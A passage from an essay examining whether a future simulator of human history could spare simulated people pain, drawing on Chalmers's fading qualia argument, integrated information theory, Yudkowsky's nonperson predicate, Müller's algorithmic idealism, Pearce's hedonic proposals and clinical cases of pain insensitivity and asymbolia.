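If each episode would otherwise have lasted an hour, the shield prevents 99.9% of the pain, cutting the total from about 11 billion years to 13 million. No one lives through all 13 million years, monstrous as the total sounds. Each person has about 2,000 bursts of pain, each 2 seconds long, and every burst seems to be the start of the episode. Exhaustion has no time to build up, and there is no dread afterwards. Most people would gladly swap the pain in their own lives for that. It is still much worse than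 no pain at all, especially if some of the bursts are burns, and a simulator that could skip the episodes instead would need a reason not to.

Faster detection shortens the pain, and it may also bring the simulator closer to the sort of instant forgetting that prevents pain altogether. A person has time to cry out in 2 seconds, but after only 0.2 seconds it is hard to say whether anything has hurt yet.

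Pain in a discarded run may still count, even though the run is no longer part of anyone's history. *Refuting Strong AI* (2019) examines a conscious program that runs from some state, is reset to that state and then runs differently. The paper treats the reset as a memory erasure. Afterwards the program reports a single unbroken stream of experience, but the stream it has lost was just as real as the one it remembers. The paper finds no answer to which stream the program was about to experience before the two diverged, and argues that resetting or copying a conscious state is impossible.

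If that were correct, rollback would be impossible. But the puzzle arises only if exactly one of the streams can be the program's future. It seems simpler to say that the program goes through both, one after the other, and remembers only the later one. In that case the program hurts as much in the 2 seconds before each reset as in any others.

### Whether repeated pains add up

A simulator might still argue that a failed rerun does no *extra* harm, because the man only has the same 2 seconds of toothache again. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent discusses a similar question about good lives. In his example, Alice is 21 and dying, and there is just time to scan her brain. Scientists could simulate the rest of her life $N$ times identically on sealed computers, or simulate $N$ different people's lives once each. Kent finds it hard to believe that the repeats are worth as much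 as the different lives, and considers two views. According to "replication futility", which one of Cannell's readers also believed, repeating Alice's life adds no value at all. According to "replication inferiority", it adds less than simulating somebody else's.

If replication futility also held for pain, only the first 2 seconds of each episode would count, and the 13 million years would shrink to about 6 million. The simulator changes something before each rerun, such as the shape of the crack in the tooth, but that wouldn't matter. Kent argues that if an exact copy of a life adds nothing, a copy in which one pixel of Alice's vision is briefly a different shade can add hardly anything.

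But some of the reasons for discounting repeated lives don't apply to pain. Kent thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices would be less interesting than one with a billion different people, but monotony doesn't make agony less bad. He also thinks it might be unfair to give Alice all $N$ lives and other people none. Applied to pain, that concern about fairness makes repetition worse, since the same man bears every failed rerun.

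Kent's remaining reason does apply to pain. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, then two runs that process it identically may amount to a single set of experiences, even if one happens later. Counting the runs is also hard, because one could imagine splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and treating the result as several computers.

The view that nearly identical experiences count only once would suit a simulator whose shield is failing, but it is hard to limit. The first 2 seconds of toothache must be nearly the same for many people, so on this view the start of most toothaches in history did no additional harm, which is absurd. (Kent himself wonders about the lives of worker ants, and warns against using such arguments to devalue groups of people.) The simulator could insist that similar pains count separately when different people have them, and that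 only repeats within one person's life add no harm. But then whether a pain counts no longer depends only on the information processing, and it is hard to see why it should depend on who has the pain. If Claparède had pricked his patient again in exactly the same way after she had lost every trace of the first prick, including the flinch, he would still have hurt her twice.

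## Whether consciousness can be switched off while a life goes on

Skipping and zombie mode help only if the person feels nothing during the time the pain would have lasted. Skipping looks safe, because the simulator computes nothing in the person's mind during that time. Zombie mode is less certain. A woman passing a kidney stone would still groan, pace the bedroom and beg her husband for morphine, while the simulator insists that her consciousness is off and nobody is in pain.

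If functionalism is true, it is hard to defend the idea that a simulator could switch off a simulated person's pain without changing the computation that produces it. On that view, a computation that does everything her pain would have done, both in her mind and in her behavior, includes the pain. To remove the pain but keep the same groans, the simulator has to run a different computation that produces the groans in some other way.

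A functionalist can allow that such a computation might exist, because behaving as if in pain isn't the same as being in pain. A good actor can writhe on stage without being in pain, because the writhing comes from different internal states, such as remembering the script and listening for a cue. The simulator might therefore let an acting program run the woman's body until the stone has passed. But the program would have to improvise all night in front of her husband of thirty years. It would need a very detailed model of her, and a sufficiently detailed model might itself be in pain.

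A simpler option for a simulator who rejects functionalism is to leave the program unchanged and move it to a machine that can't support experience.

### Fading and dancing qualia

"Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that changing the machine would almost certainly not change them. Under his principle of organisational invariance, any two systems with the same functional organisation have exactly the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on one another and on inputs, and how they determine outputs. A description of this organisation can leave out what the components are made of, but it must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation.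 Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably enough.

The fading qualia argument starts by assuming the opposite, that neurons can feel and silicon chips can't.

1. Chalmers is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache. Robot has the same functional organisation, with a chip in place of every neuron, and feels nothing.
2. Between them lies a series of systems in which chips replace more and more of the neurons, as in Karnofsky's thought experiment. All of them behave exactly as Chalmers does.
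3. Somewhere in this series the headache goes. It either vanishes when a single chip replaces a single neuron, or fades gradually.
4. If it vanished at a single step, the laws of nature would contain a sudden break unlike any we know of, at a completely arbitrary point.
5. If it fades, then somewhere in the middle is Joe, who has only the mildest twinge. Joe still complains of a throbbing headache, and on a functional view of belief he also believes he has one.
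6. Joe is rational and nothing has gone wrong with his thinking, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the headache never fades, and that Robot has it too.

John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which a patient notices that he is going blind, tries to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. A woman in zombie mode might likewise feel her pain fade and be amazed to hear herself still screaming. Chalmers replies that she could not be amazed, because her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway and nothing in the chips corresponds to a new thought.

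The dancing qualia argument adds a switch. Suppose the woman's pain would be 8 out of 10 with all her neurons and 0 with all chips. If engineers replace her brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must lower the pain by 0.8 or more. They could install the chips for that tenth beside the neurons as a backup, with a switch to select which circuit is in use. Switching to the chips would lower her pain, and switching back would restore it. She would never notice a change, even if someone flipped the switch repeatedly while she thought about nothing but the pain, because both circuits do the same job. Chalmers, whose own example is an apple that looks red and then blue, found this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

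He limits the swap to a small part of the brain because one could say that a new person had appeared if the switch replaced half of it, and that person would have nothing to compare the pain with. He admits that the argument may not cover a difference small enough to be made up of a few unnoticeable changes. But he thinks an experience is unlikely to depend equally on every part of the brain, so a single swap could probably produce most of the difference in experience.

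The trouble this causes for a pain threshold depends on what the simulator moves to the unfeeling machine. Suppose the threshold is 6 and the simulator moves only the circuits for pain. The woman is still conscious of the bedroom and her husband's voice, and she believes she is in agony, but she feels no pain. She is in Joe's position, and each time the pain crosses 6, her experience changes without her noticing, as in the dancing qualia argument. Anyone who finds these cases absurd should expect the switch to fail and the pain to continue.

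Moving her whole mind avoids this absurdity, because no conscious person remains to be wrong about what she feels. Chalmers accepts that a completely unconscious system might sincerely claim to be in pain. His argument still counts against the switch, though less directly. If a brain made entirely of chips felt nothing, then a brain made half of chips would be like Joe, conscious but wrong about what it felt, even if nobody ever built one.

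This version of zombie mode would also create the false memories automatically, because the unchanged program stores the night as it would any other. In the morning she remembers hours of agony that she never felt, and introspection cannot reveal the mistake. Chalmers sees a threat to everyone here, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly. If experience depended on such details, ours might be changing all the time without our noticing.

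Chalmers argues that the actual laws of nature probably rule out zombies, but he doesn't claim that zombies are logically impossible. He allows that experiences at the edge of attention might change unnoticed, though severe pain, such as that of a kidney stone, is seldom at the edge of attention. Running speed is a more relevant loophole, because a simulator can choose it freely. Engineers can't directly swap a circuit for one that runs much faster or slower, so the dancing qualia argument can't completely exclude the possibility that changing the speed changes what somebody feels. Chalmers replies that it would be very odd if speed made a difference when nothing else did.

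### A reply from vagueness

By 2010 Chalmers considered the fading argument the stronger of the two. Critics had attacked the dancing argument, including van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, who argue in *Let's Dance!* that it equivocates. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen therefore concentrates on Joe's case in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

Chalmers assumes that if Joe's headache isn't throbbing, it must be something fainter. Mogensen denies this, using the example of admirers who gradually replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it clearly isn't a bronze of anyone else. If a throbbing headache is a particular pattern of brain activity, then as chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same but it becomes less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. Halfway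 along, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the throbbing headache, but he definitely doesn't have a mild one. So he is never definitely both conscious and mistaken about how he feels.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't find. On this view, a single neuron would make the difference between a vivid headache and none. Mogensen argues that this isn't as strange as it sounds. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard with the pencil each time, the handwriting fades until there is no sentence on the page, but the socks it describes don't get any paler. Similarly, an experience might stay vivid until the activity that carries it fails.

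The reply also depends on holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a larger whole. Without this assumption, engineers could replace only the neurons for vision and create a Joe who was blind but insisted that he could see. Holism is controversial, though Chalmers accepts it with some caveats. One theory that conflicts with it holds that activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. But people may be unable to report such activity, so this theory would also weaken Chalmers's assumption that healthy people are generally right about what they feel. Ned Block questions that assumption more directly. He thinks Joe's introspection has obviously gone wrong, and that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove if he counts Joe as healthy merely because Joe's functional organisation is intact.

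If Mogensen is right that experience comes as a whole, replacing only the hardware of the woman's pain circuits would probably not help her. Most of her brain would still be made of neurons, so the overall pattern would still count as brain activity, and she would have the full original experience, including the pain. The simulator would have to replace nearly everything, because replacing an intermediate amount would leave it indeterminate whether she was in agony. Changing only the hardware of the pain circuits would also fail on Chalmers's view, because he thinks hardware doesn't matter to experience.

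Mogensen aims to defend theories on which consciousness requires living tissue. On these theories, people who have run on silicon all their lives would never have felt anything, so most simulators would have nothing to switch off. The reply matters more for the version of Turchin's project in which people have biological brains. If anyone could build chips that did exactly what neurons do, the chips could take over from the neurons while the pain lasted and then hand back control, along with the memories. Mogensen leaves open whether such chips are possible.

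### The same program on different hardware

Integrated information theory is the main scientific theory on which the same program could be conscious on one machine and not on another. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a single whole, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that even some very simple systems may have a little experience, but that heaps of sand, groups of people and feed-forward networks, in which signals never loop back, have none.

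Ordinary computers are poor candidates for consciousness under this theory. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran. A silicon brain would be conscious in the way we are if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. On this view, consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so nobody can establish that a system is conscious from what it does.

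A simulator who believed this could build a brain-like machine for everyday life and keep an ordinary computer for emergencies. When the woman's pain reached 6, the simulator would copy her state to the ordinary computer, run the same program there, and copy the result back once the stone had passed, and her husband would notice nothing. A feed-forward network would also work in principle, because it can imitate a network with loops for a limited time by using a fresh copy of the whole network for each step. With steps of one millisecond, an eight-hour night would take 28.8 million copies.

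Chalmers's arguments apply here too. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) considers what would happen if engineers replaced a person's neurons with digital simulations one at a time. On Tononi and Koch's version of the theory, Φ would gradually fall to almost nothing. If the person supports the theory, then even with every neuron replaced he still argues that digital simulations aren't conscious and still insists that he is. He can't consistently say both once he accepts that his own neurons are now simulations. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) likewise criticises the theory for allowing the cases Chalmers finds so implausible. Supporters of the theory can accept these cases, since they never thought behaviour was a reliable guide to experience.

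The simulator is therefore relying on a disputed theory, and the woman suffers if it is wrong. If there is a 30% chance that integrated information theory is right and a 70% chance that functionalism is, moving her to the ordinary computer for ten hours of agony leaves an expected seven hours of felt agony. The simulator also needs both kinds of machine. Moving her from one ordinary computer to another would be pointless, because under either theory she would feel the same on both.

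Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that a fine-grained copy of the brain's processes has experiences, so his "shadow-people" would have to be simulated more crudely than people who have experiences. A cruder simulation might be enough for a stranger on a bus. But a wife going through a bad night with her husband at her bedside would have to behave just like a human, and Bostrom doubts that anything could do that without having experiences.

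Turchin and colleagues suggest that if consciousness took a lot of computing power and had no practical use, simulators would leave it out to save money. Most simulated people would then be zombies, and anyone who was conscious would have some reason to think they weren't simulated. But they also mention that consciousness may be a side effect of computation in general. In that case simulators would have no separate process to leave out, and anything capable of producing the woman's behaviour might produce some experience as well.

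### Skipping and the cost in fidelity

Skipping the pain doesn't require a zombie, but the simulator must still know how the pain would have changed the person. Turchin accepts that an AI would have no reason to simulate anybody if it could calculate this without running the pain, and that otherwise its copy will be less faithful.

The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a shortcut might be accurate enough for a few gaps but too inaccurate for a whole life. Suppose each calculated day or night has a fixed chance of being right in every way that matters, and that mistakes are independent and permanent. The table shows the chance that the copy contains no mistakes at the end.

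| Chance that one calculated interval is right | After 10 intervals | After 1,000 intervals | After an 80-year life of 29,200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% | 5% |

An AI that gets 99% of intervals right can skip the ten worst nights of someone's life fairly safely, but it would still have to simulate the rest to build the person. This supports Turchin's high threshold, since the chance of a mistake grows quickly with the number of gaps. Treating mistakes as independent is a simplification. Historical records would let the AI correct some of them, while others would compound, as when a wrong decision about a job led to a different marriage.

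Turchin's reasons for simulating history make it harder to count on even a few accurate shortcuts. He recommends simulation partly because it relies on raw computing power, so it could be done by an AI that isn't extremely intelligent, which he thinks would be safer. But an AI that has to simulate people's lives because it isn't clever enough to deduce them may also be unable to deduce what a night of agony does to someone. It could skip such nights most accurately for people who left huge amounts of data, who are also the people it could most easily reconstruct without a simulation.

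Turchin's remedy of letting chance decide the outcome works best for a single decision, such as whether to buy the dental implant. Suppose a night with a kidney stone might change ten independent things about the woman, each with two equally likely outcomes. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible versions of her in the morning, and only one in 1,024 copies matches the original. Turchin would say the other versions belong to other branches of reality. He accepts that if those branches don't exist, the result is only an imperfect copy.

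A more serious problem is that in reality the changes wouldn't be independent. A commenter called MakoYass pointed out to Turchin that people's traits result from the lives they have led. If a simulator picks traits at random, most of the people it creates will have memories that contradict each other, skills they never practised, and personalities that don't fit their experience. The woman might wake up terrified of hospitals but with a happy memory of the nurses. Turchin's answer is to randomize the life instead of the mind. For example, the AI chooses an unknown surname at random, then simulates the life of someone with that name, so that everything the name affects is consistent with it.

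But this answer requires the AI to simulate the life, and skipping leaves part of it out. The AI can pick at random whether the woman has surgery and then simulate her life from there. It can't pick at random how the agony changed her, because those changes would fit together only if it simulated the night it is trying to skip. Random outcomes therefore seem a poor substitute for the effects of pain on a mind, though they can reasonably replace missing facts about what someone did.

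### When a prediction might be a person

A more accurate calculation of those effects may include somebody who suffers. Yudkowsky worried that the most accurate model of a person might be a person. To predict what the woman will say about her pain and why, a good model may have to contain something that works the way her pain does. A simulator who skipped the night to spare her would then have put someone else through it to work out her memories.

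Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know whether a shortcut that uses averages and probabilities instead of individual neurons would be too abstract to feel anything. A component labelled "abstract" is still part of a working computation, and the whole computation might be conscious.

The test Yudkowsky wanted, a "nonperson predicate", takes a computation and returns 1 or 0. It must return 1 for every person but may return either value for anything else, so a 0 proves that the computation isn't a person, but a 1 is inconclusive. A test that always returned 1 would fit the definition but would never identify a nonperson. A simulator could run several tests on the same computation, since a 0 from any of them would prove it isn't a person. He hoped that simple tests would quickly show that most of the models an AI needs aren't people, and that only models of people would need more specific tests.

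For a simulator who wants to skip a night of pain, wrongly returning 1 for a harmless shortcut is the less serious mistake, because it only means using a cruder shortcut that makes the woman's copy slightly less accurate, whereas wrongly returning 0 may leave someone to suffer unnoticed. The more accurate a shortcut is, the harder it is to certify as harmless. A statistical table of how often patients with kidney stones choose surgery is obviously not a person and should pass easily. A model that also used her diaries and medical history would be a harder case, and a simulation of her brain, the most accurate option, ought to fail.

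Yudkowsky thought a useful test might require solving only half the problem of consciousness, because the designers would have to recognise some processes as definitely unconscious but wouldn't have to explain why the others were conscious. One reader asked why an AI couldn't work out the answer for itself. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious along the way. Another exchange clarified that the AI could still reason about the general mathematical properties of a model that might be conscious, but couldn't run it.

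Everyday experience suggests that a useful prediction doesn't always require a model that suffers. The woman's husband can guess that after a night with a kidney stone she will agree to surgery, and he doesn't feel her pain when he makes the guess. Readers of the essay raised the similar case of novelists, who torment characters they understand well, though one reader worried that an AI's characters might be detailed enough to count as people. A guess like the husband's may be enough for a simulator to settle a yes-or-no decision, but it won't supply eight hours of her particular memories, let alone everything she says and does from midnight to dawn, which zombie mode needs. Yudkowsky's worry is therefore greater for zombie mode than for skipping.

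### Views on which nobody needs a switch

All of this assumes that simulated people can suffer and that the simulator's choices affect whether they do. David Pearce disputes the first assumption in HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to critics, where he says there is no evidence that simulated people would have experiences. He argues that computers already beat the best human chess players without any hint of consciousness, while some very stupid animals suffer horribly, so he sees no reason to expect that more computing power will eventually produce feeling.

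Pearce's positive theory starts from the unity of experience. Someone in pain hears a voice, sees the bedroom and feels the ache all at once, although different parts of the brain process them. He suggests that only quantum-coherent states, in which many parts of the brain form a single physical system, could explain this. He combines this idea with panpsychism, the view that the basic stuff of the world has some trace of experience. Brains would unite these traces into a mind, but digital computers would not, even though they contain them too, so a simulated person would be a zombie.

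If Pearce is right, a simulator can run the whole of history without shields and hurt nobody. But it can't bring anyone back, because the grandmother in the afterlife would smile at her family and feel nothing. Pearce admits that most scientists would find panpsychism too hard to accept, that many doubt quantum theory is relevant to consciousness, and that his reasoning isn't decisive. He even mentions that simulated minds might run on a quantum supercomputer. A simulator would need to be very sure of this theory before relying on it, because if the theory is wrong, the simulated people would feel all the suffering in the simulation.

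The physicist Markus Müller denies the second assumption. In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) proposes that an observer is an abstract state containing everything the observer currently perceives and remembers, rather than a physical object. Such states exist as numbers do, so nobody can create or destroy one. An observer's next experience depends only on the present state, and the most likely continuations are those that a short computer program could produce from it. As a result, the regularities in the observer's past usually continue.

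He applies this to Alice, a simulated guinea pig who is happily eating cabbage when the program is about to put her through a painful medical procedure. Let $P_{sim}$ be the probability that the computer takes her from the cabbage to the pain, and $P$ the probability that she herself goes on to experience it. For Müller, running the program wrongs her only if it raises $P$. He argues that a *closed* simulation, one that runs without any information from outside, never does. While Alice is still very simple, $P$ can be low whatever the computer does. Once she is complex enough, $P$ matches $P_{sim}$ because her world exists mathematically as a simple process. That world would exist even if nobody had run the program, so the computer only displays her suffering, as a documentary displays a war.

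In an *open* simulation, by contrast, programmers keep intervening or talking to Alice, so their world becomes part of the process that determines what she experiences, and torturing her is a real mindcrime. Müller's advice is "to emulate responsibly, don't talk to your simulation", or at least be nice to her.

Turchin's project wouldn't qualify for this exemption, because the AI steers its simulated history towards recorded events and so constantly brings in information from outside. A simulator who watches for pain and steps in to relieve it also opens the simulation and takes on responsibility for what happens there, although Müller thinks a small amount of intervention might make no difference. If the shield is instead an automatic rule in a closed program, the simulation stays closed, but the rule only changes which world the computer displays. It doesn't help the people in the unshielded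 world, which also exists mathematically.

Even skipping the painful periods might fail. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) argues that shutting down a closed simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected, because their next experiences never depended on the computer. If so, a simulator who stops computing the woman's mind at the first stab of pain hasn't stopped the pain. Her most likely next experience is presumably more pain from the stone. Müller also imagines a programmer who suddenly puts a giant pink rabbit next to a simulated woman's house. On his view, she probably goes on living in a world without the rabbit, and the programmer now sees someone else with the same past on the screen. By the same reasoning, the woman who wakes up refreshed after an unexplained rescue may not be the one who was in pain.

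Müller calls the theory unlikely to be true. It assumes that observers are abstract states, that all such states exist, and that simplicity governs what each of them experiences next. The theory implies that running a closed torture chamber is permissible, and many people will consider that reason enough to reject at least one of these assumptions. The theory is also unfinished. Its current mathematical model represents an observer as a string of bits that only gets longer, so it can't represent forgetting or yet describe what happens to someone whose memory a simulator erases to shield them from suffering.

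## Whether pain can be removed without damaging the person

Hedonic rewiring leaves the man with the bad tooth conscious all night, so it requires neither philosophical zombies nor gaps in consciousness. But removing pain is risky because pain is useful. It makes people drop hot pans, rest broken legs and go to the dentist, and people who can't feel it often injure themselves badly.

### Minds that run on degrees of well-being

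The psychologist Daniel Gilbert advised anyone offered a permanent happiness pill to run away, because emotion is a compass and a compass stuck on north is worthless. David Pearce replies in *Life in the Far North*, published by his own organisation, BLTC, that a compass can work at any latitude. He argues that severely depressed people are always miserable, but some of their days are less terrible than others, and that difference guides their choices. A few people are almost always happy and still prefer some activities to others. Pearce concludes that behaviour depends on how sensitive people are to better and worse, not on how good or bad they feel overall. David Hume similarly suggested in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, that hungry or weary animals might have been prompted to act by a loss of pleasure instead of by pain.

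In the future Pearce envisions, a burn would feel like a drop from very happy to fairly happy. A 2025 abstract on HedWeb describes the aim as keeping people functioning with no experience "below hedonic zero". Whether they would still function depends on how the simulator raises the bottom of the scale. The table shows ratings for four experiences on a scale from −10 to 10, and then after each of three changes to the scale.

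| Experience | Today | Negative ratings cut to zero | Scale squeezed into 0 to 10 | Everything raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good dinner | 4 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Ordinary hour | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Toothache | −6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Burnt hand | −8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Setting the negative ratings to zero destroys information, because a toothache and a burn then feel equally neutral. Squeezing the scale keeps the ratings in order but halves the gaps between them. If a person can only notice differences of half a point, the old scale had 40 distinguishable steps and the new one has 20, so some small warnings disappear. Raising every rating by the same amount, which is closest to what Pearce wants, keeps all the gaps.

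It also preserves most choices. Suppose a person compares courses of action by adding up how each hour feels. Raising every hour by $c$ changes the total for a course lasting $T$ hours to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + cT$$

where $r_t$ is the original rating of hour $t$. If two courses last equally long, both gain $cT$ and the person chooses as before. But a longer life gains more than a shorter one. A dying man who faces 100 hours at −6 has a total of −600, and might reasonably wish to die at once. If the simulator raises every hour by 10, the same 100 hours come to 400, and he will want all of them.

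Pearce's plan also relies on the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension, which the philosopher Ole Martin Moen calls "dimensionalism" and defends in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*. If that is right, moving someone with a toothache far enough toward pleasure ends the pain. But someone who eats ice cream with a sensitive tooth seems to feel pleasure and pain together. If the two are separate, improving a person's mood may add pleasure without relieving the toothache.

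Pearce can accept that his happy people would sometimes be impatient for a state to end. A man whose toothache is a 4 and whose ordinary hours are a 12 certainly wants the toothache to end, and Thomas Metzinger counts a state as feeling bad if the person wants it to end. But wanting a change isn't sufficient for a state to feel bad. People leave good parties for better ones, and nobody thinks they were suffering at the first party.

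It is harder to say whether anyone could be happy while in severe pain. Brian Tomasik's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, on the website Reducing Suffering, suggests that naturally cheerful people may already live close to Pearce's ideal, except when they are in severe pain. Their example is therefore no evidence that severe pain, which a simulator would most want to change, could be made pleasant.

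### Keeping consciousness without a sufferer

In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) treat this as an engineering problem. They expect companies to build conscious machines if consciousness helps with learning and control, and they want to keep those benefits without the suffering. They cite simulations of evolution in which alternating good and bad states motivated agents better than good states alone. This counts somewhat against Pearce's view, though a negative number in a program needn't feel bad to anyone.

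They start from Metzinger's account of suffering and reject three remedies. A machine without a model of itself couldn't relate itself to its surroundings. A machine without bad feelings would have less reason to prefer success to failure. One that constantly noticed that its experiences were only representations would probably slow down and learn nothing useful.

Agarwal and Edelman prefer to change what the machine identifies with. People normally identify with the person in their self-model, so they experience a toothache as happening to them. A machine might instead identify with the bare awareness that underlies every experience. The toothache would still occur, and the self-model would still track the tooth, but the machine would no longer feel subject to the pain. Engineers would give the machine a steady internal signal, like the one from the brainstem that keeps people awake, and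 then train it to notice that signal, much as meditators train their attention. Metzinger's similar design would have no autobiographical memory. Agarwal and Edelman hope to avoid that loss by letting the self-model run in the background, as breathing does.

A study of human meditators gives this idea modest support. In 2012 Tim Gard and colleagues gave unpleasant electric shocks to experienced mindfulness practitioners, who reduced the unpleasantness by 22% and their anxiety beforehand by 29%. People without the training showed no such effect. A reduction of that size is useful, but it leaves most of the unpleasantness in place. A simulator might train people better or edit them directly, but nobody knows how large the effect could get.

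Agarwal and Edelman's other proposals come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. In one common design, an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" evaluates the results. A machine that identifies only with the actor can't escape the penalties, but if it also identifies with the critic, it can see where they come from and expect them to stop as it improves. Identifying with the critic may not relieve its suffering, though, since self-criticism also hurts people. Agarwal and Edelman concede that it wouldn't help a machine with unattainable goals.

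Agarwal and Edelman also suggest switching off the self-model, and with it consciousness, during routine work, with "sentinel" programs to restore it for difficult choices and emergencies. This is almost the reverse of Turchin's proposal, which would have the man go on acting without consciousness during the worst of the toothache. If Agarwal and Edelman are right about what consciousness is for, Turchin's shield removes it just when it is most useful.

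Neither author claims to know whether any of this would work without making the machine worse at its job. In *Conscious AI is Artificial Slavery*, Edelman (2026) still treats the question as open and supports Metzinger's moratorium.

### Life without the signal

Some people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues traced one form of the condition to a gene called *SCN9A*. They had first heard of a boy in northern Pakistan who pushed knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him. They then studied six people from three related families who had never felt pain. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until they limped or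 stopped using a limb.

They could still feel warmth, cold, pressure and tickling normally, which suggests that a simulator could remove the pain signal with little effect on the rest of touch. The gene carries the instructions for a channel, Nav1.7, that pain-sensing nerves use to fire. But other researchers found in 2011 that people without a working Nav1.7 can't smell either, because the nerves in the nose use the same channel. Although real genes often do several jobs like this, a simulator could avoid the problem by disabling the channel only in the simulated pain nerves.

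The injuries are harder to avoid. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall describe a Canadian student, known as Miss C, who burned herself as a child by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of the window. As an adult, she didn't shift her weight when she stood or turn over enough in her sleep, and this gradually ruined her joints. She died of infections at 29.

Miss C's joints were destroyed largely because she didn't feel minor discomforts, such as that of standing still for too long, which most people would barely call pain. The suffering that critics of simulation worry about, however, comes mostly from severe and prolonged pain. This suggests a compromise: the simulator could cap pain at level 3 on a ten-point scale and leave milder pain unchanged. A person would still shift position, stop biting a sore tongue and drop a hot pan, though perhaps not quickly enough. A broken leg would hurt no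 more than a sprain, so people would need other ways to tell how badly they were injured.

Medicine is already moving towards reducing the pain signal instead of eliminating it. *CRISPR*, a 2025 review for anaesthetists, describes how researchers used a modified gene-editing tool to suppress Nav1.7 in mice without cutting the gene. The treatment produced lasting relief in three models of pain and didn't affect the animals' movement. But mice can't report whether they miss anything, and a few months in a cage is a poor test of how well a person would avoid everyday injuries over fifty years.

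A simulator might instead replace pain with a harmless alarm. The surgeon Paul Brand tried this with patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet, many of them because of leprosy. His team built sensors that signalled dangerous pressure with a sound or a light, but patients often ignored the warnings. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling. Patients who wanted to finish a job switched the device off. Brand concluded that the warning had to hurt and that the patient must have no way to disconnect it.

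This suggests that replacing a toothache with a metallic taste might not work, because the man would know what the taste meant but might keep putting off the dentist. Unlike Brand, a simulator could make the hand pull back automatically and make the taste impossible to ignore. But a taste that nobody could ignore until they had a tooth out would probably be unpleasant too.

### Pain that doesn't bother anyone

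In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, patients recognise pain but don't seem to mind it. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988, all with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. The patients didn't react normally to pain or threatening gestures, and some smiled or laughed when doctors hurt them.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek argues in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that these patients have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. He thinks that pain without unpleasantness no longer moves people to act or alerts them to a threat. A simulator who removed the unpleasantness would therefore have to give people another reason to protect themselves.

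Colin Klein disagrees in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015). He thinks these patients have lost a basic kind of care for their own bodies. On Klein's view, a pain is a command to protect some part of the body, and people obey such commands only if they care about the body. The pain itself may be entirely normal. If so, to reproduce asymbolia the simulator would have to make people indifferent to what happens to them, a much greater change than deleting a component of pain.

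Klein's reading explains the poor reactions to threats better. Someone who no longer minds pain still has good reason to dodge a hammer, because it might break a bone. But strokes and injuries rarely damage only one function, and six patients are too few to show whether the damage separately impaired their sense of danger. Even if Klein is right about asymbolia, there may be other ways to make pain less unpleasant. Patients on morphine often report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and they haven't stopped caring about their bodies.

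Surgeons have tried to do something similar by cutting or burning part of the anterior cingulate cortex. NeuroBriefs (2026) describes this region as handling how awful a pain is, rather than its location or strength, but notes that the division is imperfect. The operation helps some people with chronic pain, but Ronald Cohen and colleagues found in 1999 that it also left patients with attention problems and made them less likely to act unprompted. A newer, more selective approach has been tested in mice. Corinna Oswell and colleagues, whose 2026 paper the NeuroBriefs article discusses, recorded nerve cells in this region in mice with chronic pain. Morphine reduced the signs that pain distressed the mice but left their reflexes intact. The team then built a gene therapy that quieted the opioid-sensitive cells and had much the same effect.

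Adam Shriver proposed using such findings on farms in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009). He expected factory farming to continue for a long time whatever philosophers said. Researchers had already bred mice that reacted normally to heat and pressure but didn't avoid places where they had been hurt, and he thought farmers might one day raise pigs and cattle with the same change. These animals would still pull away from a sharp edge, but the pain would distress them less.

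Critics object that animals that don't learn from injuries will get hurt more often, and that a caged sow that felt no pain would still be bored, frightened and unable to move around. Others fear that livestock that feel no pain would remove the pressure to reform farms. Some also feel that engineers should change the cage and leave the animal alone. The philosopher Paul Thompson discusses hens bred to be blind, which seem to cope better with overcrowding. The idea repels many people, even if the hens are better off.

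Shriver can reply that being repelled doesn't help the hens. If the cages are going to stay, it seems worse to keep animals in them that suffer. But his argument depends on the engineer having no power over the farm. Someone who runs a simulation controls the conditions in it, so they can't justify removing pain by saying that somebody else insists on those conditions.

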